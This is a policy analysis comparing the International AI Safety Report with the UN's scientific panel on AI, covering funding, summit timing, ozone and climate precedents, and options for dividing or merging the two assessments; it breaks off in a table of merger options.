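There is little sign so far that the two bodies compete for money. Germany, Japan and Spain fund the Panel and provide nominees for the Safety Report. The two bodies could start competing if the UK looked for partners to share the Safety Report's costs, because it would probably approach the same countries.

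The Panel also depends on the UN's budget, which is not very secure. The UN had to return the unspent part of its budget to member states, even when that included contributions they had never paid. Before introducing the Preliminary Report, Guterres told reporters that member states had agreed on 30 June to end this requirement on a trial basis. The reform helps, but it does not make states pay on time.

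Expert reviewers are likely to be scarcer than money. If the UN Panel adds a round of outside review for its comprehensive report, as its plans for wider consultation suggest, it will need people who know the research on AI agents, biological misuse and labour markets. Many of these people already review the Safety Report on top of their regular jobs.

The UN has clear advantages in the competition for press attention. The Secretary-General introduced the Preliminary Report in person, and the co-chairs then took questions from reporters at ten news organisations, including Reuters, AFP, Al Jazeera, the Economic Times of India and the South African Broadcasting Corporation. The AFP reporter compared the Panel with the IPCC, but nobody asked about the Safety Report. Xinhua, China's state news agency, summarised the findings in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*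 (2026) and covered the thematic brief on the day of its release in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). Both stories follow the UN's press releases closely, so the Panel's own wording reached readers almost unchanged.

Unlike the UN, the Safety Report has no resident press corps. Its team announced the 2026 edition through PR Newswire, a commercial distributor, and relied on participating governments to spread the findings. Some do this well. The Australian government, for example, has a page for the report, updated in June 2026, that lists the Australian organisations that contributed. Such a page may reach fewer people than a UN press conference, but officials looking for the report can find it there.

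The UN Panel's 40 scientists also have to compete with other parts of the UN for press coverage. On 2 July, the day after the Preliminary Report came out, the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include several heads of state or government, the chief executive of Nvidia, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

### The AI summits and the Global Dialogue

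The Safety Report's main audience is the AI summits, and the UN Panel's is the Global Dialogue. The two forums differ in who attends and how they run.

All 193 member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The agenda had four themes: opportunities, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Only one closely matches the Safety Report's current subject. Some participants in the July meeting called the Dialogue the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract.

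The summits are less inclusive, but they attract the people who run AI companies. According to a reporter at the July press conference, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were in India for the February summit. A report on technical safeguards is useful at a meeting attended by the companies that build them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI favours the UN in this contest. Its Preliminary Report lists the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits among the venues where governments, developers and scientists already meet, and calls all of these venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It presents a UN platform as a promising way to hold such discussions continuously and with every country present. The report says this platform would complement the existing venues, but summit organisers might see this as an attempt to replace the summits, particularly because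 the panel has to report to the UN's own forum.

The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* independently supports this criticism. It says that the summits still rely on informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, and that this limits their long-term effect on policy. Each new host can therefore decide how prominent to make the Safety Report.

The summits have also moved away from safety, the subject that led to the Safety Report. The name changed from AI Safety Summit in 2023 to AI Impact Summit in 2026. BAKOM names two priorities for 2027: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. These are closer to the UN Panel's mandate, which covers opportunities as well as risks, than to the Safety Report's focus on emerging risks from the most advanced AI. The Safety Report's audience could now prefer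 the UN Panel's report.

| Date | Safety Report and AI summits | UN Panel and Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Second full edition (3 February); India AI Impact Summit (16–20 February) | General Assembly appoints the members |
| March 2026 | | First meeting (3 March) |
| June 2026 | | Co-chairs brief the General Assembly (19 June) |
| July 2026 | | Preliminary Report (1 July); first Global Dialogue, Geneva (6–7 July) |
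| September 2026 | | First thematic brief (21 September) |
| May 2027 | | Second Global Dialogue, New York; first comprehensive report due |
| June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit (21–22 June); no new edition announced | |
| From September 2027 | | High-level review of the Global Digital Compact |
| 2028 | Summit planned, with a host already announced | Members still in office; no Global Dialogue yet mandated |

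The two reports came out nearly five months apart in 2026, so governments had time to absorb the first before the second arrived, though nobody is known to have planned the gap.

The gap will shrink to between three and seven weeks in 2027, when the second Global Dialogue is due in May and the Geneva summit opens on 21 June. If each meeting gets its own report, small ministries will have to read two long assessments and prepare two delegations in the same season. Many will send their best people to only one of the meetings. Journalists will have a similar choice, and the second report won't seem newsworthy unless its content differs from the first.

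Switzerland is well placed to limit the damage because its officials deal with both the Safety Report's team and the UN. It will host the summit at Palexpo, the exhibition centre where the first Global Dialogue met. It also nominates an adviser to the Safety Report and co-convenes the ITU's annual AI for Good summit in Geneva.

After that, the UN Panel's forum is less secure than the Safety Report's, even though it has a stronger legal basis. The summit series has hosts lined up through 2028, despite having no charter. A General Assembly resolution backs the Global Dialogue, but as participants in the July meeting pointed out, its mandate currently allows only one more meeting. The Panel's members serve until early 2029 and must write a report every year. Unless the Assembly extends the Dialogue, they will have nowhere to present their report for 2028.

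## What happened when other fields had parallel assessments?

Overlapping assessments of the ozone layer and of climate change have had three outcomes. In the 1980s, scientists replaced competing ozone reports with a single international one. A few years later, a small group of climate advisers gradually stopped its work after governments founded the IPCC. More recently, the IPCC has written joint reports with other bodies while staying separate from them. The first two outcomes depended on conditions that the AI assessments mostly lack. Joint work would be easier to copy, at least in its simplest form.

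### Ozone: several reports become one

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. That ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Scientists gave governments several estimates of how much ozone would be lost. In 1976, a US National Academy of Sciences panel put the eventual loss at 7.5%. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the Academy had since raised its estimate to 16.5%, while a British government report questioned the significance of such figures.

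Robert Watson, a chemist, took charge of NASA's upper-atmosphere research in 1980. In *Interview with Dr. Robert Watson* (2015), recorded in 1995, he recalls at least six or seven assessments within about two years, from NASA, the National Academy, two UN agencies, the European Community and the British government. He says industry and others looked at the differences between the assessments rather than at what they had in common. *NASA and the Environment* (Lambright, 2005) quotes him making the same complaint about policymakers, even where the reports "said basically the same thing".

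Watson opened NASA's own report to the other sponsors rather than asking them to give up theirs. Since 1977, US law had required NASA to report to Congress on ozone every two years, and the agency had the means to do so because it controlled about 70% of federal spending on ozone research. Watson invited Adrian Tuck, a scientist then working for the British government, who replied that he could not join a NASA programme. Watson asked whether it would help if the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, ran the project, and Tuck said it would. NASA, two other US agencies and WMO co-sponsored the report, which came out in 1982.

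The title page of the next edition, WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* (1985), lists seven sponsors: NASA, the same two US agencies, WMO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the European Commission and the West German research ministry. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed. According to the opening chapter, *Introduction and Science Summary*, they held more than 30 small meetings between November 1984 and May 1985 to draft the chapters. In July, 32 people spent a week in the Swiss village of Les Diablerets criticising the drafts, and the chapters went to the printers at the end of the year.

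Watson recalls that some of the differences almost seemed to disappear once the scientists met. Their models still gave a wide range of results, but all showed that adding chlorine and bromine would reduce ozone at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. That shared result had been easy to miss in separate reports.

He also says that the sponsors could suggest names but had no say over who wrote or reviewed the text, which made it "almost as free from politics as you can ever get an assessment". That is a little generous, since five of the 32 people at Les Diablerets represented sponsoring agencies and Watson was a NASA official. Lambright also cites a scholar who found the reasons for such broad participation more political than scientific. Watson and his colleagues wanted to stop other countries from dismissing the findings as American research, so they invited some scientists who had little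 to contribute but might stir up interest in their own countries.

The joint report's effect is harder to judge. It came too late to influence the Vienna Convention of March 1985, in which governments agreed to protect the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. It was ready for the talks that led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which froze CFC production and then halved it. But in May 1985, British scientists had announced a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Watson thought the discovery mattered to European governments, though he says the United States had already settled its position without it. The joint report gave negotiators a common starting point, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the discovery.

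The consolidation lasted. The protocol requires its parties to convene expert panels before they review its controls. NOAA, one of the original US sponsors, describes a later edition as the most recent of seven international assessments.

This was possible because governments were negotiating limits on specific chemicals and needed a shared estimate of the damage, and because one well-funded agency was willing to share credit for a report it had to write anyway. The AI assessments, by contrast, do not serve a treaty, and each sponsor has its own reasons to keep a report. There is also less reason to combine them, because there are only two and no government is known to have played one off against the other.

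Like Watson, Bengio knows most of the people involved, but he does not control either body's budget. Watson thought that a chair who took a public position on regulation would have a conflict of interest. He says he avoided taking one until 1985, when a senator asked him directly and he supported a freeze and a cut of about 20%. But according to Lambright, Watson sided with industry in 1984 in calling for a delay to further bans. Watson found it difficult to stay neutral even though he tried, and Bengio, who takes part in policy debates outside the UN Panel, has set himself a looser rule.

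### Climate: governments replace a small group of scientists

In October 1985, scientists at a meeting in Villach, Austria, concluded that the first half of the 21st century could bring a rise in global temperature greater than any in human history. They attended as individuals, not as government representatives. At their suggestion, WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986. Each organisation nominated two of its six members.

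*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) gives a detailed account of what went wrong with the group. (Agrawala had worked for the IPCC as an analyst but is frank about its faults.) The group had no precise mandate and no budget. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and one of its six members, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". It did not have to report to the governing bodies of its three sponsors, let alone to governments.

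Another member raised money from a private foundation for two workshops in 1987, though many of the advisory group's members had little control over them. Participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala argues that the science could not support such a general threshold, and that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement that scientists were not qualified to make for everyone else.

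By then, governments had started work on a replacement. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted a climate treaty and had written to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action. US agencies disagreed about how to respond. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty, but the White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. It also had its own assessment under way, which was competing with the international one for many of the same scientists.

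The agencies compromised by proposing an assessment run by governments. Officials who opposed a treaty got more time, while those who wanted one got a process that could draw in other countries. The US government also wanted to keep Tolba from controlling the climate talks as he had the ozone talks. WMO's executive council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" in June 1987, before the two workshops and a year before the hot summer of 1988 that people often credit with creating the IPCC. The new panel first met in November 1988.

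Other governments also had reasons to agree. Limits on greenhouse gases would affect energy and land use in every country, so the stakes were much higher than for CFCs. Most of the scientists at Villach had also come from developed countries. The International Science Council, which succeeded one of the advisory group's sponsors, writes that policymakers wanted a body under the direct control of national representatives.

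The advisory group met for the last time in 1990, without anyone having to abolish it. That year the IPCC published its first report, which overshadowed the papers from the 1987 workshops. Bolin, by then the IPCC's first chair, served on both bodies while the IPCC displaced the advisory group.

Governments gained a process they trusted. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, believed that taking part in the IPCC had taught many officials about climate change and made them readier to negotiate. Review also became far more thorough. For one volume of the 1995 report, 700 experts from 58 countries commented on the drafts, a review too large for six unfunded advisers to manage.

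The IPCC gave up some independence in return. Agrawala notes that many people regard its government-approved summaries as politically negotiated, which has at times damaged their credibility. Scientists also lost the freedom to propose limits independently, though if Agrawala is right about the 1987 threshold, that was partly an improvement.

In membership, the Safety Report is comparable to the advisory group and the UN Panel to the IPCC, with Bengio in Bolin's role. But the UN Panel differs from the IPCC in who controls the text, because governments have no more say over the Panel's text than they had over the advisory group's. Neither existing body would therefore satisfy a government that wanted an IPCC for AI.

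The Safety Report is also much stronger than the advisory group was, because it has paid staff and government nominees. WMO and UNEP helped create both climate bodies, so they could move their support from one to the other. The General Assembly has no such power over a report that the UK commissions.

Displacement also depended on a powerful government pushing for it. In 1987, that was the United States, which in 2026 voted against the UN Panel's membership. The motive it had in 1987 could return, in the United States or elsewhere, if states began negotiating binding and expensive limits on AI. Those states might then want to approve the science themselves, and could replace both assessments with a third.

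### Joint reports from separate bodies

As the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, many manufacturers replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but do warm the climate. The protocol therefore encouraged the use of gases that a climate treaty was meant to limit. Companies in developing countries worried that they would have to replace their equipment twice, once for each treaty.

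The IPCC assessed climate science, and the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) assessed substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The two bodies held a joint meeting in 1999 and then published separate assessments, but many users still could not find the information they needed in one place. In late 2002, the parties to the climate convention invited the two bodies to write a joint report. A month later, the parties to the Montreal Protocol asked for "one single integrated report", a request reproduced in UNFCCC's *Cooperation with Relevant International Organizations* (2003).

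The IPCC's *Proposals for Special Reports, Methodology Reports and Technical Papers* (2003) sets out the plan and warns that separate reports would duplicate effort and be less complete than a joint one. Each body named three people to a steering committee, which proposed authors from both communities and divided the coordination by expertise.

| Part of the report | Coordinated by |
|---|---|
| How ozone loss and climate change affect each other; effects of the substitute gases | IPCC's working group on climate science |
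| Ways to replace the old chemicals and cut emissions, by use (refrigeration, foams, fire protection and others) | IPCC's working group on reducing emissions, with TEAP |
| Production capacity and future demand for the substitutes | TEAP |

The IPCC budgeted about 631,000 Swiss francs for four meetings of the lead authors, plus a share of the cost of an approval session, which took place in Addis Ababa in April 2005. Governments in the IPCC approved the summary. A library catalogue describes the full report as accepted by the IPCC's working groups "but not approved in detail".

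TEAP had helped to write the report, but the IPCC's rules governed its approval.

Assessing both treaties together revealed a gap between them. The IPCC's *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005) estimated that old equipment, foams and stockpiles still held gases equivalent to about 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2002. Roughly three-quarters of this was CFCs, and neither treaty required countries to stop them from leaking. The IPCC and TEAP then resumed their separate work, and UNEP lists a supplementary report that TEAP produced for the Montreal Protocol.

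The IPCC and IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, chose a lighter arrangement, co-sponsoring a four-day online workshop in December 2020 on how climate change and species loss affect each other. A joint steering committee selected the 50 participants, whose report appeared in June 2021 after outside peer review. Neither panel endorsed its conclusions, and no government delegates approved them. The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2011) classes co-sponsored workshops as supporting material, separate from the panel's own reports. A full joint report would probably have had to satisfy two assemblies of governments, whereas in 2005 only the IPCC had one.

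Both projects relied on each body having a clearly separate field, and the joint work dealt with questions where the fields met. The two AI assessments have no clear boundary between their subjects, so any proposal to divide the work between them would first have to create one. Members of two treaties asked for the 2005 report, but no group of governments has yet asked the AI bodies for a joint text.

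The AI bodies have one advantage over the IPCC and IPBES, because neither AI body needs government approval to publish. They would still have to agree who makes the final decisions on a joint text, because their rules on this differ. A workshop report without formal endorsement would not require that agreement. The UN Panel's members could probably hold such a workshop with the Safety Report's writers without a new mandate, since they are already allowed to consult outside experts.

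## Should the work be divided between them, and how?

Dividing the work makes sense, but the best-known plan no longer fits the bodies that exist. In August 2024, researchers proposed a slow UN assessment written with governments and a fast one written by scientists. The UN then set up a fast assessment written by scientists, and nobody set up the slow one. The most workable division now is for the Safety Report to assess the technical evidence on the most advanced AI, and for the UN Panel to use that assessment to work out the consequences for all countries. The Safety Report would have to publish first, but in 2027 the UN Panel is due to publish before it.

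### The argument for two tracks

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) made the fullest case for dividing the work. It came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its 24 authors did not necessarily agree with every point. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped write the Safety Report and so had some stake in its future.

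They begin by describing an ideal assessment. It would appear at least once a year, cover every important subject, meet high scientific standards and use current data from around the world. Governments would accept its findings, and it would not prescribe policy. They then argue that these aims conflict in three ways.

- **Breadth and speed.** Writers can cover the risks of advanced AI fairly quickly if they cover nothing else. But many countries worry more about missing out on AI, and the authors name China and France among them. Adding benefits and wider social effects would attract these countries, but it would also give the writers more to do and governments more to argue about.
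- **Rigour and up-to-date evidence.** Peer review takes time, and AI researchers often publish important work without it. Companies hold much of the newest data and choose what to release. Checking such material every year is hard work even on a narrow subject.
- **Independence and political acceptance.** Scientists working alone can take on uncertain questions, such as forecasts, that governments would be tempted to politicise. But governments are more likely to accept findings that they helped to write. Their involvement slows the work and can soften it, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

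Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single process can do all of this, so the work should be split between two. The UN would run a broad assessment over several years, written jointly by scientists and officials, as at the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues value the negotiation as well as the report, because the officials involved later work in other international talks and in their own ministries. A separate body would publish at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control its text, and governments might only endorse the list of questions.

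The paper recognized that the UN was leaning another way, since drafts of the Global Digital Compact already described annual assessments. It warned that a purely technical, scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on AI risks and still miss the legitimacy that universal membership offers. But it conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

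The argument is weakest where it moves from two processes to two organisations. A single organisation could publish a slow report under one set of rules and a fast one under another. The authors considered this and gave two reasons against it. A political track at the UN might compromise the independence of a scientific track alongside it, and the UN had no secretariat that knew advanced AI as well as the UK's institute did. Money and recruitment could fix the second problem. The first is harder to fix, but it arises only if the UN has a political track.

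### Who could host the scientists' report?

The paper treats the UK as a temporary host for the fast report. It calls for a permanent host with secure funding and rates three candidates on four criteria. Competence covers money, expertise and contacts. Independence means that no government or company can capture the work. Robustness means that the work can continue through disputes among the host's members or funders. Inclusiveness means involving at least the countries that do most to develop and deploy advanced AI.

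| Candidate host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The AI safety institutes were the obvious successors, because one already ran the secretariat. They had technical staff and good access to companies, but they were new and their funding varied widely. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported that the UK's institute had £100 million until 2030 and the American one $10 million for 2024–25. It also noted criticism that the institutes' close relations with industry might affect their impartiality. (Araujo and Guest also worked on the Carnegie paper.)

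The institutes mainly test AI models, so a report they hosted would often have to assess its own host's evidence. The UK's institute already has this problem with the Safety Report, although independent writers decide what goes into the text. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of institutes could pause the development of dangerous models. A network with that power would find it even harder to look neutral when assessing the science behind its own decisions.

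The network's "strong" rating for robustness now looks too high. Pouget and colleagues thought a small group of friendly countries doing technical work was unlikely to fall out badly, but the United States, which belonged to the network, nominated nobody to the 2026 Safety Report.

The **OECD** has the best record of producing regular expert reports, including its *Economic Outlook*. It also runs a scheme through which developers of advanced AI report on their safety practices. But its 38 members are mostly rich, and they usually decide by consensus, so one government could obstruct the work. China is not a member. It is a "Key Partner", along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, but the authors doubted that it could take part as an equal.

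The **International Science Council**, a non-governmental organisation of scientific bodies from many countries, is the most independent of the three and has close ties to the UN. Its weakness is that its funding often comes project by project. The climate advisory group of the 1980s, which one of the council's predecessors co-sponsored, had the same problem. The paper also describes the council's committee on Antarctic research, which has produced sound science on climate change while governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

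The institutes and the OECD both fail the paper's minimum standard because neither includes China as a full member. The British-sponsored Safety Report has had the opposite problem since 2026, with a Chinese nominee but no American one. The International Science Council could probably include scientists from both countries if someone paid for it. Neither the institutes, the OECD nor the Council is known to have offered to take over the report.

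### The place the UN's advisers had in mind

The UN's advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, a few weeks after the Carnegie paper and reached a different answer. The report mapped existing efforts to govern AI and found three gaps: many countries had no part in the main initiatives, the initiatives had no reliable way to work together, and nobody made sure that governments and companies kept their promises.

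The advisers described the UN as an "enabling connector" between the OECD, the G7, the AI summits and others. They did not want it to fill every gap itself, and accepted that it should sometimes leave the work to others. Their diagram of this role shows institutions but does not assign them subjects, so it gives little help in deciding who should cover cyberattacks or jobs.

The advisers proposed a scientific panel of 30 to 50 independent members that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could help development, and occasional reports on new risks. The panel "should partner with and build on" work by the OECD and others, including the report the UK had commissioned. The advisers expected it to collect and explain findings, but not necessarily to do its own research.

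The advisers wanted specialised bodies to produce the evidence and the UN then to make it useful to everyone. They thus favoured the kind of UN body that the Carnegie paper warned against, but they expected it to draw on partners for technical depth. No partnership with the Safety Report is known to have followed.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business group, tried to write a similar sequence into the panel's mandate. ICC (2025) suggested that the panel should "synthesize, distil and collate" information from bodies such as the OECD and the AI safety institutes, and that any analysis of capacity-building should build on existing initiatives to avoid duplication. The ICC's members include companies that prefer to deal with fewer official bodies, but its point about duplication was sensible. The panel's final mandate is to assess existing research, which allows it to work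 this way but doesn't require it to.

### Does the case for two tracks survive?

Of the models Pouget and colleagues examined, the UN Panel most resembles the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). Governments supply UNSCEAR with data, request reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and UNSCEAR does not cover the economic benefits of nuclear technology. The UN Panel covers a fast-moving science and its economics, and governments have even less contact with its drafts than with UNSCEAR's.

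Their warning about diluted content was half right. Because the panel covered so many topics, the Preliminary Report gives little detail on biological misuse and safeguards. But it does not play down the risks of advanced AI, and it expresses more worry about loss of control than the Safety Report does.

The warning about legitimacy is harder to test after less than a year. The General Assembly's vote on the members gave the panel far more political recognition than the Safety Report has. But governments do not approve the panel's text, so the UN has gained the legitimacy of an open process without the commitment governments might have if they helped write it.

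The paper's account of the trade-offs holds up well. To combine breadth, annual publication and independence, the UN Panel gave up depth, outside review and government ownership. But the division of labour the paper proposed has not come about. The UN and the Safety Report now both run quick assessments led by experts, and no body does the slow work with governments that the paper described as the UN's natural strength.

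The Global Dialogue is a partial substitute. Guterres said at the July press conference that it would begin to turn the panel's science into shared action, according to the United Nations. But governments there discuss a finished report, which commits them much less than drafting one together. The authors had admitted that an IPCC for AI might be too ambitious, since later bodies modelled on the IPCC have struggled to match its influence and intergovernmental institutions have become more prone to deadlock.

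Depth still justifies a separate report on advanced AI, but speed and independence no longer do, because the UN Panel has both. A team that writes only about advanced AI can examine safeguards at length, which a panel that must also cover farming, schools and languages cannot do. Having two sponsors also provides a backup in case the General Assembly rewrites the panel's mandate or the UK stops paying for the Safety Report.

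### What the authors have said since

None of the 24 authors is known to have published a new case for dividing the two assessments since the UN Panel began work. But several have written about related questions, and at least one has supported a much closer connection between them than the 2024 paper did.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out a detailed design while states were negotiating the panel's rules. Trager had been a core contributor to the Carnegie paper. The new proposal kept that paper's deep government involvement but dropped its slow schedule. A council of 40 states would approve an annual report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 states.

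Four working groups, including one on AI capabilities and risks, would do most of the technical work. The UK's AI institute would vice-chair the capabilities and risks group on behalf of the wider network of institutes. Morse and colleagues argued that this would keep the UN's work in line with the Safety Report and make it easier to integrate the two reports "if so desired". The group could also time its publications to suit the AI summits.

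The proposal would have put the fast technical work inside the UN, with the Safety Report's host helping to lead it, which is very different from having two separate tracks. It was also inconsistent, because it barred current government employees from the main expert committee but gave a government institute a senior role in the working group that would cover the most disputed subject. The General Assembly created neither the council of states nor the four working groups.

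Eight of the 24, including Claire Dennis and Trager, contributed to a January 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin School, as did Bengio. The memo also used the phrase "two-track", but applied it to the summits. In one track, a core group of leading AI countries would discuss the governance of advanced AI. In the other, a broader group would discuss AI in the public interest. The memo described the summits as an "agile complement" to the UN's wider dialogue and suggested aligning meeting schedules and sharing information.

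In July 2026, after two more summits and the creation of the UN Panel, the Oxford Martin School renewed the case for two-track summits, with Trager and Bengio again among the authors. Bengio, who leads the UN Panel, evidently still sees value in a smaller forum for advanced AI. The proposal is consistent with a separate technical report for the summits' core group, but it concerns who attends the meetings, not who writes which assessment.

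### Four ways to divide one finding

Suppose that in mid-January 2027 a national AI safety institute publishes a test in which AI agents, without human help, broke into a realistic copy of a medium-sized company's network in most of their attempts. Governments would want to know whether the test was sound and whether the result holds for real networks defended by people. They would also ask which defences work, who is most exposed, and whether agents with these skills are harder to control.

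Suppose also that someone commissions a third edition of the Safety Report for the Geneva summit in June, and the UN Panel publishes its comprehensive report for the Global Dialogue in May. The table shows who would write what under each division. It allows about two months for a Key Update, which is quick but plausible for a single finding.

| Division | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| By subject | June: quality of the test, technical defences, control of agents | May: effects on hospitals, banks, small firms and countries with few security specialists |
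| By speed | Mid-March: Key Update on the finding | May: fuller assessment, including any repeat tests |
| By audience | June: technical account for regulators, testers and AI companies | May: account for officials in all 193 member states |
| In sequence | Mid-March: Key Update on the technical evidence | May: consequences for different countries, starting from the Key Update |

#### By subject

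This comes closest to what the Safety Report's team attempted when it narrowed the 2026 edition. It works well for subjects that only one report covers, such as children's rights, but badly for this finding, because the questions depend on one another. For example, judging how exposed a hospital is requires knowing which defences stop the agents. The panel's warning, as summarised by UN News (2026), treats problems in cybersecurity, labour markets and the control of future systems as consequences of the same agents.

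Both reports would have to describe the test and judge how serious it was, so a few pages would still overlap. The UN Panel has already published a brief on the control of agents and would have to leave that subject to others. Its members answer to 193 states and could not easily tell them to consult a report sponsored by Britain. The dates are also a problem, because the UN Panel would describe the consequences in May, before the technical assessment came out in June.

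#### By speed

The Carnegie paper favored giving the UN the slower work. But the UN panel has promised thematic briefs on developments "as they arise", and its members are unlikely to give up their quickest way of reaching governments. If they published a brief on the break-ins in March, it would almost entirely duplicate the International AI Safety Report's Key Update.

The UN Panel could instead write the quick brief, and the Safety Report could provide a fuller assessment in June. This is closer to recent practice, because only the UN Panel is known to have published on the Hugging Face breach. But the quick brief would be less carefully checked, and it would go to every government, including those with the fewest specialists to question it.

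Either way, two groups would assess the same finding a few months apart. Some of that duplication is useful, because other researchers might have repeated the test against live defenders by May or June, and the later report could then correct the earlier one.

#### By audience

Different readers need different things. A regulator wants to know which tests to require of developers, and a finance ministry with no AI specialists wants to know whether its banks are at risk. The United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels make their work directly applicable to the decisions their readers face.

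However, this division leaves the most duplication, because both groups would have to assess all the evidence before explaining it. One group of experts could write two versions of its findings with much less effort. The audiences also overlap. Every country that nominates an adviser to the Safety Report is a UN member, so its officials would receive both accounts and have to reconcile them. The summits' audience also changes from one meeting to the next. The UN's advisory body found that Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the declaration at Bletchley but not the ministerial statement at Seoul six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse.

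#### In sequence

Here the Safety Report's team would check the test, compare it with earlier work and review the available defences. The UN Panel would read the Key Update in March, consult other sources and write mostly about the consequences. It might explain that large banks could afford the best defences while district hospitals could not, or that some countries had nobody to call after an attack. Governments would then discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue, as they already do.

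The remaining duplication would be small but necessary. If the UN Panel copied the Key Update, any mistake in it would reach all 193 states under the UN's name. The panel's members would need to check the main conclusions and say where they disagreed. They would also need to be free to publish if the Key Update were late or never appeared.

Politics could be a bigger obstacle, because some governments may object if the UN's account of a major risk begins with a document from a British secretariat. Pouget and colleagues advised the UN not to rely on one outside report for its analysis of advanced AI, in case some states felt excluded and rejected the result. The panel could reduce the problem by also using evidence from researchers and testing bodies in countries that have no part in the Safety Report.

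For this finding, the sequence is still the best of the four options. It uses the Safety Report's technical depth and the UN Panel's wide membership, and neither has to ignore a subject within its mandate. The rest can be divided by subject, with the UN Panel alone covering matters such as languages and farming. Quick briefs would still cause overlap unless the two groups told each other what they were writing.

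### The links a sequence would need

Pouget and colleagues list several ways to connect two assessments. The most formal is a memorandum of understanding, in which the UN would publicly request the other body's report each year and explain how it planned to use the report. Each body could give the other membership or observer status. They could also hold joint events, present work on overlapping subjects, and share advisers, experts or staff. So far, the Safety Report and the UN Panel have mainly shared people.

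A memorandum of understanding between the two groups would be awkward at present because the Safety Report is a project, not an organisation. The UK government would probably have to sign for it, which would draw attention to its British sponsorship, and some states might dislike that. A permanent host such as the OECD could sign more easily. Until there is one, the two groups could exchange outlines and hold a joint session on the evidence without a formal agreement.

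The paper also warned against too much coordination. If one report has to wait for the other, a delay in either holds up both. Pressure to reach matching conclusions could make the scientists less independent, and it would make agreement between the two reports even less informative than it is now. The reports could still come out in sequence without one body waiting for the other, as long as their dates fit together. The Safety Report's team could commit to a date, and the UN Panel could use whatever had been published by then.

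Formal links may matter less than good work published on time. For example, the UK government commissioned the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change. UN bodies drew on the review without any formal arrangement, to the benefit of both. The UN Panel already uses the Safety Report in this way, though it could be more open about doing so.

The two groups could also share access to company data. The Carnegie paper suggests that trusted intermediaries collect confidential information from AI developers, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to researchers. For example, an intermediary might gather reports of real break-ins that companies would not publish under their own names. Both assessments need such evidence. A critique in Tech Policy Press found that the UN Panel's claims about capabilities rely heavily on material from developers and organisations close to them.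 A single intermediary would save companies from answering the same questions twice, but both reports would then share any errors in its data.

For the sequence to work in 2027, the Safety Report's team would need to publish by about March, well before the summit that would normally set its deadline. A full edition by then is unlikely, as nobody is known to have commissioned one. The UK could more realistically ask for a Key Update on AI agents, and it could do so without waiting for a new host or an agreement with the UN.

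## Should the two be merged, or one give way to the other?

As long as the UK keeps paying for the Safety Report, the case for merging it into the UN Panel is weak. A merger would give governments less to read, but they would depend on a single institution. The General Assembly may revise the Panel's terms in its 2027–28 session, and the United States voted against its members. Merging would make more sense if the UK stopped paying, because bringing the Safety Report's writers into the UN's work would be better than losing them. The Panel already has the authority to start bringing them in.

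### Four options and their supporters

| Option | What would change | Closest public support |
|---|---|---|
| The UN Panel absorbs the Safety Report | A working group of the Panel assesses advanced AI, and the separate report stops | Morse and colleagues mention it as a possibility |
| The Safety Report becomes a formal input to the UN Panel | Both continue, and the UN explains how it uses the Safety Report | Pouget and colleagues; a looser version from the ICC |
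| The Safety Report ends | The UN Panel continues alone | None known |
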